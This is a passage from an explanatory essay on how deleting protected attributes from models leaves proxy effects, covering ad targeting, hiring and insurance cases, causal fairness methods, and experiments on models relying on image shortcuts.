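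The experiment can't show which online behaviour stood in for gender or age, because outsiders can't inspect the model. The researchers did not accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement, and the results can be explained without assuming that it did. The tool was designed to find people similar to those on the list. If nearly everyone on the list is a woman, behaviour more common among women is part of what they have in common.

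More skew arose after the audience had been chosen, because Facebook's predictions of who will find an ad relevant affect who sees it. When the researchers sent different job ads to one roughly balanced Special Ad audience, 72% of the people who saw an ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those who saw an ad for artificial intelligence jobs were men. Changing the inputs to the audience tool could not have prevented this, because the skew arose in a different part of the system.

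In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing case with the US Department of Justice and agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences. In 2023 it introduced a different approach, the Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who have seen a housing ad with everyone eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race. When the two groups differ, the system adjusts how the ad competes for space to bring them closer.

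A system like this needs the protected attribute, or an estimate of it, to measure the gap it is correcting. It also takes the eligible audience as given, so it can't repair a skew that the advertiser's choices introduced. Matching the proportions does not guarantee that more people see the ad, because a platform could meet the target by showing it to fewer people in the group that used to see it most.

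### Guesses and fitted weights

After losing access to a variable, both the employers and the Facebook tool still made decisions that tracked it or harmed a group associated with it. But the employers guessed the missing information, while the tool used patterns in its data. The GED certificates in Agan and Starr's experiment show how much the results of these two methods can differ.

Among young men without college degrees, the draft reports that 43% of those with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a high school diploma. That 25-point difference was more than five times the difference between black and white men, so an employer who wanted to avoid people with records would have done much better to look at an applicant's credential than at his name. Yet employers gave the GED no significant weight, before or after the ban, and ignored the one-year gap between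 jobs. Agan and Starr conclude that employers were relying on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race.

A model trained to predict convictions from the same applications would have put most of its weight on the GED and much less on race, which was a weaker predictor. If a variable is deleted, such a model shifts weight onto whatever correlates with it in the data, as the retirement example showed. People may instead shift weight onto whatever they associate with the variable, accurately or not. However, a model trained to copy employers' past callback decisions would also reproduce their mistakes.

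When people make the decisions, the effect of hiding a fact depends on what they assume in its place. Doleac and Hansen describe a study by Wozniak, who found that black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains among low-skilled black men. The tests let applicants show they did not use drugs to employers who would otherwise have judged them by race. Conversely, EconoFact, which publishes summaries of economic research, reports that banning credit checks on applicants reduced the job-finding rate of black job-seekers by 7% to 16%.

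More information does not always help the group it describes. Doleac and Hansen also cite Autor and Scarborough's study of a national firm that introduced personality tests, on which minority applicants tend to score lower. The tests led the firm to hire more productive workers but did not change the racial mix of its staff. A test harms a group only if the results are worse than the employer already expected, so hiding the results helps the group only if the employer's beliefs are more favourable than the truth.

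### Insurance prices and the law on proxies

Insurers set prices from claims data, which makes them more like the Facebook tool than the employers. In its 2011 Test-Achats judgment, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums. From December 2012, insurers could no longer use sex to set premiums, but any difference in claims between men and women remained. They therefore still have a reason to put more weight on things that correlate with sex, such as a driver's occupation or type of car.

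To test whether occupation became a proxy for sex after the ban, a researcher could compare quotes for the same invented driver, changing only the occupation. If the surcharge for jobs done mostly by men grew after the ban, and claims in those jobs had not risen, occupation would probably be a proxy for sex. Comparing average premiums before and after the ban is a weaker test because they also change with repair costs and competition.

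US law treats an employer's guess differently from a model's correlation. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from treating applicants differently by race or sex, even when they rely on an accurate generalisation. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a pension plan that relied on women's longer average lifespan. An employer who uses an applicant's race to guess whether they have a criminal record therefore breaks the law, though Agan and Starr note that such cases are notoriously hard to prove.

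If race is not an input and nobody intended to use it, a person who objects to the result usually has to claim disparate impact. In August 2019 the US housing department proposed letting companies that use predictive models defeat such a claim by showing that none of the model's main inputs was a substitute or close proxy for a protected trait, and that the model predicted something legitimate, such as credit risk.

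Sapiezynski and colleagues objected that the proposal relied on much the same idea as Special Ad Audiences. A model built from many weak predictors could also satisfy the proposal, since none of them would be a close proxy on its own.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review the regulations that contain them (Executive Order 14281). Applicants can still sue employers under this doctrine, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But someone who suspects that a hiring model uses proxies may have to prove it without the government's help, and usually without access to the model.

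## Can a causal model remove the influence that deletion leaves behind?

Deleting a variable doesn't remove its influence, because the remaining variables take over its share of the prediction. A designer who keeps the protected attribute during training can measure that share and then remove it. Several methods do this, and they differ in how much of the attribute's influence they remove.

### Holding the attribute constant

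*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed the simplest correction. The designer trains the model with the protected attribute included, so that each variable gets its own weight, then gives everyone the same value of the attribute, such as the average, when making predictions.

In the retirement example, the employer would keep the model trained on both inputs, Y = 0.5A + 0.3X, and set A to its average of zero for every applicant. The predictions are then 0.3X, so their slope on age is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, compared with 0.36 after deletion.

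The remaining 0.18 is the effect of experience itself. Two applicants with the same experience get the same score whatever their ages. Scoring on experience is acceptable if the employer may consider it and nothing unfair caused older and younger applicants to differ in experience. It would be harder to defend for women whose careers are shorter because firms used to refuse to hire them. Those refusals would still affect the women's scores even if the model held sex constant.

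Pope and Sydnor were concerned with variables such as zip codes and credit scores, which regulators sometimes want to ban altogether. They say their method eliminates proxy effects and allows better predictions than banning the variables does. They illustrate it with data from an American programme that predicts which unemployed people will need help to find work. In the retirement example, banning experience as well as age would leave the employer with nothing to predict from.

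Actuaries have developed the same idea, which they call discrimination-free pricing. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) takes its definitions from earlier work by Lindholm and colleagues. The best-estimate price is a customer's expected claims given everything the insurer knows, including sex. The unawareness price is the expected claims given everything except sex. For the discrimination-free price, the insurer calculates the best-estimate price for a man and a woman who are otherwise alike, then averages the two, weighted by the shares of men and women among all its customers.

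Suppose half of a car insurer's customers are builders, 90% of them men, and the other half are nurses, 90% of them women. A male builder costs 700 a year in claims, a female builder 500, a male nurse 600 and a female nurse 400.

| Occupation | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | 680 | 600 |
| Nurse | 420 | 500 |

The unawareness price for builders weights the male price at 90% and the female price at 10%, so a female builder pays close to the male price. The discrimination-free price weights the two equally in both occupations. This reduces the price difference between the occupations from 260 to 100, which is the true difference between a builder and a nurse of the same sex.

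Men still pay 590 on average and women 510, because more men are builders. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which the protected attribute adds nothing to the permitted information. There is therefore no proxy effect to remove, but the prices still fail the three most popular tests of fairness between groups. The paper calls this puzzling. It is less puzzling if the tests concern differences in outcomes and the pricing method concerns only how the insurer arrived at them.

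Averaging can also leave the insurer short of money. If male builders cost 800 instead of 700, average claims are 595 per customer but the average discrimination-free price is only 575. The pricing method allows other weights for this reason. In this example, average prices would match average claims if the insurer counted men as 58% of its customers.

The insurer needs to know the sex of past customers to calculate such a price, but it can quote the price to a new customer without knowing theirs. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to insurers that hold this information only in a privacy-protected form.

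### Cancelling the effect of a proxy

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues start from a causal graph and ask the designer to label some of the variables that the protected attribute affects. A resolving variable is one that the attribute influences in a way the designer accepts. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In 1973 the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants, but the rates within departments were about equal, as Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi recount in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020). More women had applied to departments that were hard to get into. If applicants chose their departments freely, department is a resolving variable, and the path gender → department → admission is acceptable.

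In this framework, a proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects and that the designer thinks should not affect the prediction. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning because it excludes a surname that shares a cause with ethnicity but is not affected by it.

A sceptic objects to every directed path from the attribute to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a more lenient person accepts every such path unless it passes through a proxy.

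Under the benevolent view, a variable exhibits potential proxy discrimination if a directed path from the protected attribute reaches it through a proxy. Anyone can check this by looking at the graph. The discrimination is only potential because two paths from the proxy can cancel each other out. A predictor R is free of actual proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)).

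In other words, the spread of predictions stays the same if someone moves the whole population from one value of the proxy to another.

Suppose a lender serves two equally large racial groups and codes them as A = +1 and A = −1. P is the wealth of the applicant's neighbourhood, on the standard scale, and X is the applicant's savings. The lender has decided that neighbourhood is a proxy. Let

P = 0.6A + noise,

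X = 0.4A + 0.5P + noise,

R = wP + vX,

where w and v are the weights that the lender has to choose, and the noise terms are independent of each other and of race.

Deleting neighbourhood sets w to zero, but each unit of neighbourhood wealth still raises savings by 0.5 and the score by 0.5v. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that deleting the proxy is enough when no directed path leads from it to any of the remaining inputs. Here one does, so the lender follows their procedure:

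1. Intervene on the proxy by replacing its equation with P = p.
2. Substitute the other equations into the score, which gives R = (w + 0.5v)p + v(0.4A + noise).
3. Require the term with p to vanish, so that w = −0.5v.
4. Train the remaining free weight, v, on past loans, using R = v(X − 0.5P).

The score now counts only the savings that the neighbourhood doesn't account for. If an applicant's neighbourhood became two units richer, their savings would rise by one, and the formula would subtract one. The lender has to include the neighbourhood in the formula to cancel its effect.

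The figure of 0.5 must be the causal effect of neighbourhood on savings. If the lender estimates it by regressing savings on neighbourhood alone, it gets 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, because race affects both. Using 0.74, the score would fall by 0.24v for every unit of neighbourhood wealth, and the lender would penalise people for living in richer areas. Including race in the regression gives the correct 0.5, if race is the only common cause of neighbourhood and savings.

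Race still affects the corrected score, since X − 0.5P equals 0.4A plus noise. The benevolent view permits this because that path doesn't run through the neighbourhood. A sceptic would also subtract 0.4A, which means using each applicant's race in the formula. A lender that did this would score two applicants with identical finances differently because of their race, which anti-discrimination law usually forbids. In a purely theoretical paper, Kilbertus and colleagues found no general way to remove the objectionable paths and keep the accepted ones without access to the protected attribute.

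### What would the prediction have been for someone else?

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, set a stricter standard for individuals. A prediction about a person is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, with everything about them that depends on group membership changed to match.

Suppose a job applicant is one unit above average in both age (A) and experience (X), and that experience equals 0.6 times age plus a personal component. The first step of the calculation is to infer the personal component from the data, which gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second is to change the applicant's age to the average, zero. The third is to recompute everything that age affects, so experience becomes 0.4. Pope and Sydnor's formula, 0.3X, scores the real applicant at 0.30 and the hypothetical one at 0.12, so it isn't counterfactually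 fair. A formula that uses only the personal component, 0.3(X − 0.6A), scores both at 0.12.

This suggests a general recipe, which is to use only variables that the protected attribute doesn't affect. The requirement is costly, as the retirement example shows:

| Method | Slope of predictions on age | Variation in Y explained |
|---|---|---|
| Use age and experience | 0.68 | 52% |
| Delete age | 0.36 | 36% |
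| Train with age, then hold it constant | 0.18 | 27% |
| Use only the part of experience that age doesn't explain | 0 | 6% |

The loss of accuracy was smaller in Kusner and colleagues' own test. They predicted the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students from their college grades and admission test scores. They assumed that race and sex had affected both. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data and 0.894 with race and sex deleted. One counterfactually fair model, which used the parts of the scores that race and sex did not explain, had an error of 0.918. Another, which inferred each student's underlying "knowledge", had an error of 0.929.

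The researchers also checked whether the first two models were counterfactually fair by simulating students whose race or sex was different. Both models failed the test for race, though the model that left out race and sex failed by less. Both looked fair for sex, but only because sex had little effect on the scores. The simulation used the researchers' own causal model, so it can't show whether that model is right.

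Another of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that prices on the colour of the car alone overcharges this group. If it uses both colour and race in a linear model, the negative weight on race exactly cancels the effect of the group's preference for red, and the price depends only on aggression. The model that includes race is fair, and deleting race makes it unfair.

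Pope and Sydnor's correction does even worse in this case. Suppose the redness of a car is X = 0.6A + 0.8U and accidents are 0.5U, where A is race, U is aggression, and the two are standardized and uncorrelated. The model with both inputs is 0.625X − 0.375A, and its predictions have a slope of zero on race. After deletion, the model is 0.4X, with a slope of 0.24. The correction holds race constant, which leaves 0.625X, with a slope of 0.375. A red car is weaker evidence of aggression in a group that likes red anyway, and the weight on race accounts for that. The correction drops this weight but keeps the full weight on colour. Discrimination-free insurance prices have the same flaw, since they average over the attribute in the same way.

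So holding the attribute constant is a good idea in the retirement example but a bad one here, and a regression can't show which case applies. The user has to know whether the permitted variable affects the outcome or is only a sign of something else that does.

### Allowing some paths and not others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the attribute, including the Berkeley applicants' choice of department. Path-specific fairness lets the designer rule out only some. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines it by changing the attribute along the paths that the designer considers unfair, while every other path carries the person's actual value. The decision must stay the same. If the designer considers every path unfair, the definition reduces to counterfactual fairness. (Path-specific objectives for AI agents apply the same device to the effects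 of an agent's actions.)

In the Berkeley admissions case, a designer could forbid the direct path from gender to admission and allow the path through department. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) also treats causal models mainly as a way to state such judgements openly.

This flexibility can leave the inflated weight in place. Suppose the employer declares that the path from age through experience is fair and only the direct path from age is not. Then 0.3X satisfies the definition, but so does the 0.6X that deletion produced, because neither formula uses age except through experience. The definition restricts which paths are allowed but doesn't limit the weight on a permitted variable. Kilbertus and colleagues' framework likewise doesn't limit the weight on a resolving variable. To remove the inflation, a designer has to compare the weight with what experience itself contributes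 to the outcome, as Pope and Sydnor do.

### Someone has to draw the graph

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as a variable that is affected by the attribute and that "we choose to label as a proxy". Choosing a label works for a single variable such as neighbourhood, but it is less practical for 101 weak clues that reveal a person's group only in combination. A chest X-ray consists of pixels, so it has no variables to label.

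*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, presents algorithms that look for parts of a model that correlate closely with a protected attribute and influence the output. Such a part may combine many inputs, so the search could catch proxies that a column-by-column check would miss. But a search for age proxies would also find experience, and somebody would still have to decide whether the employer may use it.

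The data often can't settle which graph is right either. Makhlouf and colleagues invent a school system that looks fair because it fires 5.8% of teachers whose classes started the year with weak students and 5.8% of those whose classes started strong. But in their graph, a school's location affects both the level of the class and the chance of being fired. In poor areas, most classes are weak and firing is rare. In rich areas, the system fires 25% of the few teachers with weak classes and 7% of those with strong ones. Under this graph, the system would fire 13% of teachers if they all had weak classes and 4.4% if they all had strong ones.

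Suppose instead that the arrow between location and class runs the other way, because rich families move to areas where the classes are strong. The data stay the same, but location is now an effect of the class level. There is then no common cause to adjust for, and the overall effect of a weak class on firing is 5.8 minus 5.8, or zero. Two people with the same records could therefore reach opposite verdicts.

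Kilbertus and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct two graphs that produce identical data and an identical best predictor, so no test that uses only the data can distinguish them. In one graph, the protected attribute reaches the prediction only through a resolving variable, while in the other it also does so through paths the designer rejects.

Experiments would show which way an arrow in a causal model points, but counterfactual fairness also depends on assumptions that experiments generally can't test. Kusner and colleagues concede that these assumptions are generally impossible to falsify even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. They recommend treating a causal model as provisional. In other work, they developed a way to make a predictor approximately fair under several rival models at once, which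 helps if the true model is among them.

### Hidden common causes

A causal graph may lack a variable even if all its arrows point in the right direction. In the lending example, parental wealth could affect both where people live and how much they save. Without data on parental wealth, the lender might estimate the effect of neighbourhood on savings as 0.6 instead of 0.5. Subtracting 0.6P would then lower the score by 0.1v for each unit of neighbourhood wealth, and the proxy would influence the predictions again.

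*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018) shows that an unobserved common cause can make the effect along a path impossible to calculate, however much data there is. In such cases, *PC-Fairness* (2019) calculates a range that must contain the effect. This avoids the false precision of a single figure, but a wide range may include both fair and unfair values.

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measured how quickly the guarantee breaks down. They returned to the law students and assumed a graph in which race affects college grades and test scores, and college grades also affect test scores. They built a predictor that is counterfactually fair if nothing else links grades and test scores. They then supposed that a hidden cause also links them, which gives the parts of each that the graph leaves unexplained a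 correlation p. Under this second model, they computed the grades and test score each student would have had as a member of another race. They averaged the squared difference between the predictions for the real and hypothetical students, where zero means the predictor is perfectly fair.

Unfairness rose noticeably as soon as p moved away from zero. It then rose only gradually between correlations of about 0.1 and 0.9, before climbing faster again. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. A second test used the 2014 staff survey of Britain's National Health Service to predict employees' health from their satisfaction with their job, their manager and the organisation. For these three variables, a program searched for the most harmful pattern of hidden correlations up to a given limit, and the resulting curve had the same shape.

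The early jump matters in practice because a hidden correlation of 0.1 would be easy to overlook, but it may not be entirely real. The 2019 paper suggests that a slight model misfit could have caused the jump, and that the rise above 0.9 may be a numerical problem. Kilbertus still could not exclude the numerical explanation in his 2021 thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*.

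In both tests, two ordinary models, one with race and one without, scored as less fair than the causal predictor at every level of hidden correlation. This is limited evidence for using a causal model even when it is wrong, because the researchers measured the ordinary models differently. They compared each one's predictions with those of the causal predictor, and did not check how much its predictions would change if a student's race were different. By that measure, any model that disagrees with the causal predictor counts as unfair. The tests also covered only hidden causes that the features share with each other, not causes that a feature shares with race.

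The method is more useful for checking a particular model. A designer can decide how much unfairness is too much, find the smallest hidden correlation that would produce it, and ask experts in the field whether one that large is likely.

### Can anyone intervene on race?

A deeper objection is that even a complete causal graph cannot make sense of setting a person's race to another value. In a 2018 article on the dangers of counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination, the law professor Issa Kohler-Hausmann argues that one cannot switch a person's race and leave the rest of the person unchanged, because being black in America partly consists of how other people and institutions treat you. Switching race without changing that treatment would alter little more than skin colour, but if the treatment changes too, it is unclear in what sense the result is still the same applicant.

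*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that somebody must choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the real one. Suppose we ask what test score a black law student would have got if she had been white. We have to decide whether she would still have had the same parents, household income and school. Each choice gives a different score, and therefore a different standard of fairness.

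Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They regard an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, putting a different name on a job application changes the race that an employer perceives. Agan and Starr did this in their study of criminal records, and readers can understand their results without a theory of what race is.

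Kilbertus and colleagues avoid the problem by intervening on proxies such as a name or the language spoken at home. They agree that interventions on race itself are hard to conceive of and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial, and give this as a reason to separate the attribute from its proxies. However, their guarantee covers only the proxies that someone has specified.

These replies work well when a decision-maker reacts to a person's apparent race at a single moment. They are less convincing for the law school predictor, which depends on the grades a student would have earned if they had grown up as a member of another race. Experiments with names can't measure those grades. Pope and Sydnor's correction doesn't need them, because it compares real people from different groups who are alike in the other recorded variables. But the designer still has to decide whether those variables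 should get the weight they do, which car color should not have in the red car example.

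## When one shortcut is blocked, does a model rely more on the others?

A causal model can cancel a proxy's effect only if someone has identified the proxy. Designers often know about only some of the unwanted cues in their data, so they block those and miss the rest. The best experiments on what happens next come from image recognition, where a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in training but stops doing so when conditions change. Shortcuts, like proxies, survive training because using them improves the score.

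### Cars, backgrounds and fire hydrants

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a set of images that each show a car pasted onto a background with another object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, 95% of urban cars appear in an urban scene, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object next to them, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars mostly appear with country scenes and objects, such as forest roads and cows.

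A cue is aligned if it points to the right class and flipped if it points to the wrong one. The researchers chose the background and the object independently for each car, so both cues are aligned in 90.25% of the training images, only one is flipped in 9.5%, and both are flipped in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000.

Ordinary training reached 97.6% accuracy on test images weighted in these proportions. The table shows how many percentage points each method's accuracy fell from its own score on that mix when cues were flipped. A negative number means accuracy rose.

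| Training method | Background flipped | Object flipped | Both flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Reweighted by background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Reweighted by object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Balanced by background | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced by object | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |

Reweighting focuses training on whichever combination of car and cue has the most errors. Balancing discards images until all combinations are equally common. Both methods need someone to label the cue in every training image. Each reduced the loss from the labelled cue and at least doubled the loss from the other one.

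Some of the jump from 15 points to 60 may be due to having less data, because balancing on one cue leaves only 800 training images. But even with reweighting, which keeps every image, the loss from a flipped object rose from 11 points to 27.

Other methods try to infer the shortcut from what a partly trained model has learned, without using labels. One of them, EIIL, suppressed a different cue depending on how long that model had been trained. With a model that had seen the training data once, EIIL cut the loss from a flipped background to 4.2 points and raised the loss from a flipped object to 24.7. With a model that had seen the data twice, the losses were 21.5 for the background and 6.8 for the object. Li and colleagues attribute this to the order in which a network learns the cues. After one pass, the network's answers matched the background in 83% of images and the object in 61%. After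 two passes, both figures were just over 70%.

The same group also found a shortcut in the ImageNet photo collection, where many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a standard network fell from 76% to 49%. Training on restyled images reduced the network's reliance on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. This is weaker evidence than the UrbanCars result, because ImageNet has only 50 test images of cartons, so the six-point difference is only three images.

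Li and colleagues' remedy is to train a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and then combine these layers. On UrbanCars, this kept all three losses below six points, but the designer must list the shortcuts in advance. The researchers left the theory of the effect to others.

### Losing accidental support

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proposes such a theory. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped develop the theory, draft the proofs and design the experiments. The central result is short enough to check by hand.

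In the model, an image has a core feature, which the classifier is supposed to use, and several shortcuts. Each feature points to one of two classes and has a salience, which measures how strongly it influences the decision. For logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted evidence, the salience of a feature that is right with probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Salience is 1 for a feature that is right 73% of the time, 1.5 at 82%, and 2 at 88%.

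The designer blocks a shortcut by giving it a random value in every training image, so that it no longer says anything about the label. Alavi assumes that, within each class, the shortcuts are independent of one another, as they are in UrbanCars. For images whose core feature points to the right class,

margin = core + aligned unblocked shortcuts − flipped unblocked shortcuts,

where each term stands for a salience. The classifier is right if the margin is positive.

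Suppose the car has a salience of 1, the background 2 and the object 1.5.

| Images | Nothing blocked | Object blocked | Background blocked | Both blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues aligned | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Background flipped | 0.5 | −1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Object flipped | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Both cues flipped | −2.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

For example, an image might show an urban car on a forest road with a hydrant beside it. Before blocking, the car adds 1 and the hydrant adds 1.5 toward the correct answer, while the road subtracts 2, leaving a margin of 0.5. Blocking the object shortcut removes the hydrant's 1.5, so the margin falls to −1 and the classifier gets the car wrong.

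The weight on the background is unchanged, so the model relies on it no more than before, but the hydrant no longer offsets it. Alavi describes this as a loss of accidental support. The same could happen to a loan applicant from a favoured district whose shopping history counts against them. If the lender blocks postcode, the applicant loses the advantage that offset their shopping history.

In general, blocking an aligned shortcut makes the model misclassify a group of images it previously got right if the group's margin was positive but no larger than that shortcut's salience. Yet the margin of the worst group always improves, in this case from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that the accuracy of the worst group therefore never falls as the designer blocks more shortcuts. It may not rise either, since a margin of −1 is still a wrong answer. In the example, blocking the object alone causes the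 model to misclassify one more group and doesn't correct its answer for any other.

Blocking only some shortcuts is enough when the core outweighs the remaining ones combined. If the object had a salience of 0.8, the designer could block the background and leave the object unblocked.

Li and colleagues' results provide a check on this theory. If the background is completely blocked, flipping it should make no difference, so the model should lose as many points when only the object is flipped as when both cues are flipped. After balancing by background, these losses were 36.4 and 35.8 points. After balancing by object, the model lost 60.2 points when only the background was flipped and 62.4 when both cues were. The losses did not match after reweighting, probably because the model still relied somewhat on the labelled cue.

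The match shows that the blocked cue dropped out, but not whether the model relied more on the other cue. The images with both cues flipped are more informative, because they would have gained nothing if the remaining cue had taken over all of the blocked cue's influence. Balancing by background nearly halved their loss, which suggests that lost support explains much of the damage. Balancing by object barely helped them, so the object's influence may have moved to the background, or the smaller training set may have made the car harder to learn.

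### Blocking some shortcuts in trained networks

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each shortcut matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi trained networks with each of the 16 possible sets of shortcuts blocked, then tested each network on all 16 combinations of flipped and aligned shortcuts.

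With no cues blocked, the classifier was 99.2% accurate on images like the training data but got every image wrong when all four cues were flipped, so it had learned almost nothing about cats and dogs. Blocking all four cues made it far more robust, with about 71% accuracy on the worst group, but lowered its accuracy on images like the training data by 26 points, to about 73%.

Partial blocking did roughly what the theory predicts. When Alavi blocked a cue that was aligned in a group of images and left a flipped cue unblocked, accuracy in that group fell by 33 points on average. Of the statistically significant changes, 98% went in the predicted direction.

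One prediction failed. Further blocking should not have hurt groups whose flipped cues were all already blocked, but those groups lost 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the loss to pictures in which the animal is hard to recognise and the model had been using the aligned shortcuts to get the right answer.

In a larger version of the test with eight shortcuts, Alavi blocked four. On images where only unblocked shortcuts were flipped, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Training the network to ignore four shortcuts had not taught it to ignore shortcuts in general.

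The figure of 47.3% is close to what a majority vote among the four unblocked cues would give if the animal had no influence. There are 15 ways to flip at least one of the four cues. In four of them, only one cue is flipped and the vote is still right. In six, two cues are flipped and the vote ties, so it is right half the time. In the other five, three or four cues are flipped and the vote is wrong. On average, the vote is right in 7 of the 15 cases, or 46.7%.

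Partial blocking did much less harm in a test with birds. Alavi pasted photographs of land birds and water birds onto land or water scenes and added a watermark to some of them. The background matched the label 95% of the time, and the watermark matched it 90% of the time.

| Shortcuts blocked | Background flipped | Watermark flipped | Both flipped (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
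| Background | — | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | — | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.2% |

Blocking the background lowered accuracy on images with a flipped watermark by about four points and raised worst-group accuracy by 27. Blocking the watermark led to a loss of about six points and a gain of 19. This network had already been trained on a large collection of photographs and could recognise the birds well, so the core feature was strong. The cat and dog network was trained from scratch and had much weaker evidence to fall back on.

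Blocking only the background also made the bird classifier vulnerable to editing mistakes. An automatic tool meant to replace the background may also change the bird while the label stays the same. Alavi imitated this by swapping in a bird of the other class in 5% of the edits. With only the background blocked, accuracy on the worst group dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Bad edits make the bird look like a less reliable clue than it is, while the watermark looks as reliable as before. Suppose the bird points to the right label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. If about 5.6% of the edits are bad, the bird agrees with the label in only 90% of the edited images, and any more bad edits would let a flipped watermark outweigh it. If the designer also blocks the watermark, the bird is the only clue left, and in this idealised case it remains useful until half the edits are bad. The classifier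 with only the background blocked tolerated fewer bad edits than the 10% Alavi had predicted. After the experiment, Alavi revised the prediction to 3% to allow for the unequal numbers of land and water birds.

### When the weight does move

The weights in Alavi's logistic model stay the same because each shortcut supplies separate evidence. Suppose instead that, in training, the hydrant appears exactly when the background is urban. The two then supply the same evidence, with a total salience of 2, and a model with a mild penalty on large weights splits this equally between them. An urban car on a forest road with a hydrant has a margin of 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If the designer randomises the object, the background's weight rises to 2 and the margin falls to −1. Here the model does rely more on the background, just as the retirement model put more weight on experience after losing age. The worst group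 doesn't benefit, because its margin is −1 both before and after.

Weights can also rise without changing any decision. If every training image has all its cues aligned, a network trained for long enough tends towards the max-margin boundary, which separates the two classes by the widest margin. In this case, salience depends on how large a feature is in the input, not on how often it is right. With the same saliences as before and the overall size of the weights held fixed, blocking the object multiplies the remaining weights, the background's and the car's alike, by √(4.5/3), or about 1.22. The decisions still follow Alavi's rule, but a researcher who measured only how strongly the score responds to the background would report increased reliance.

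Some trained networks seem to pick up new shortcuts. In one of three runs that Alavi examined with eight shortcuts, the ordinary network did not use a small checkerboard pattern. After Alavi blocked four of the other cues, the checkerboard had about as much influence as the remaining three, which lost support can't explain. *MiMu* (2025), a study of transformers (the type of network behind most language models), suggests that a weak shortcut can make a model rely less on a strong one. If so, blocking the weak one could increase reliance on the strong one, but the paper offers this as a hypothesis and calls the interactions between shortcuts unknown.

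Weight can also move towards a shortcut when a designer tries to suppress it with a general penalty. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied models that use three kinds of feature: known concepts, which experts have identified as causes of the outcome; unknown concepts, which are causes that nobody has labelled; and shortcuts, which are only correlated with the outcome. The designer can't tell the unknown concepts from the shortcuts, so the penalty applies to both.

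Suppose the outcome is the sum of two unknown concepts, U₁ + U₂, and a shortcut S happens to equal that sum almost exactly in training. The correct model gives each concept a weight of 1 and S a weight of zero. An L1 penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights, which gives 2 for the correct model and 1 for a model that uses only S, so it favours the shortcut. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. Among models that fit the training data, it is smallest when each concept has a weight of 1/3 and S has a weight of 2/3.

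Hong and colleagues found this pattern in simulated data. L1 moved all the weight onto the shortcut, while L2 spread it over the shortcut and the unknown concepts. They also state as a proposition that L2 never increases the weight on a shortcut. The example above contradicts this, and they report that L2 increased the model's dependence on the shortcut in this experiment.

The penalties worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known concepts. The model could use those concepts without penalty, so it did not need the shortcut. But this result held only for linear models, not for a neural network.

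One method, which penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated causal effect on the outcome, succeeded in all the linear simulations. But the researchers set the estimate to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, so they had already identified the feature to suppress. A designer with estimates that good would already have solved most of the problem.

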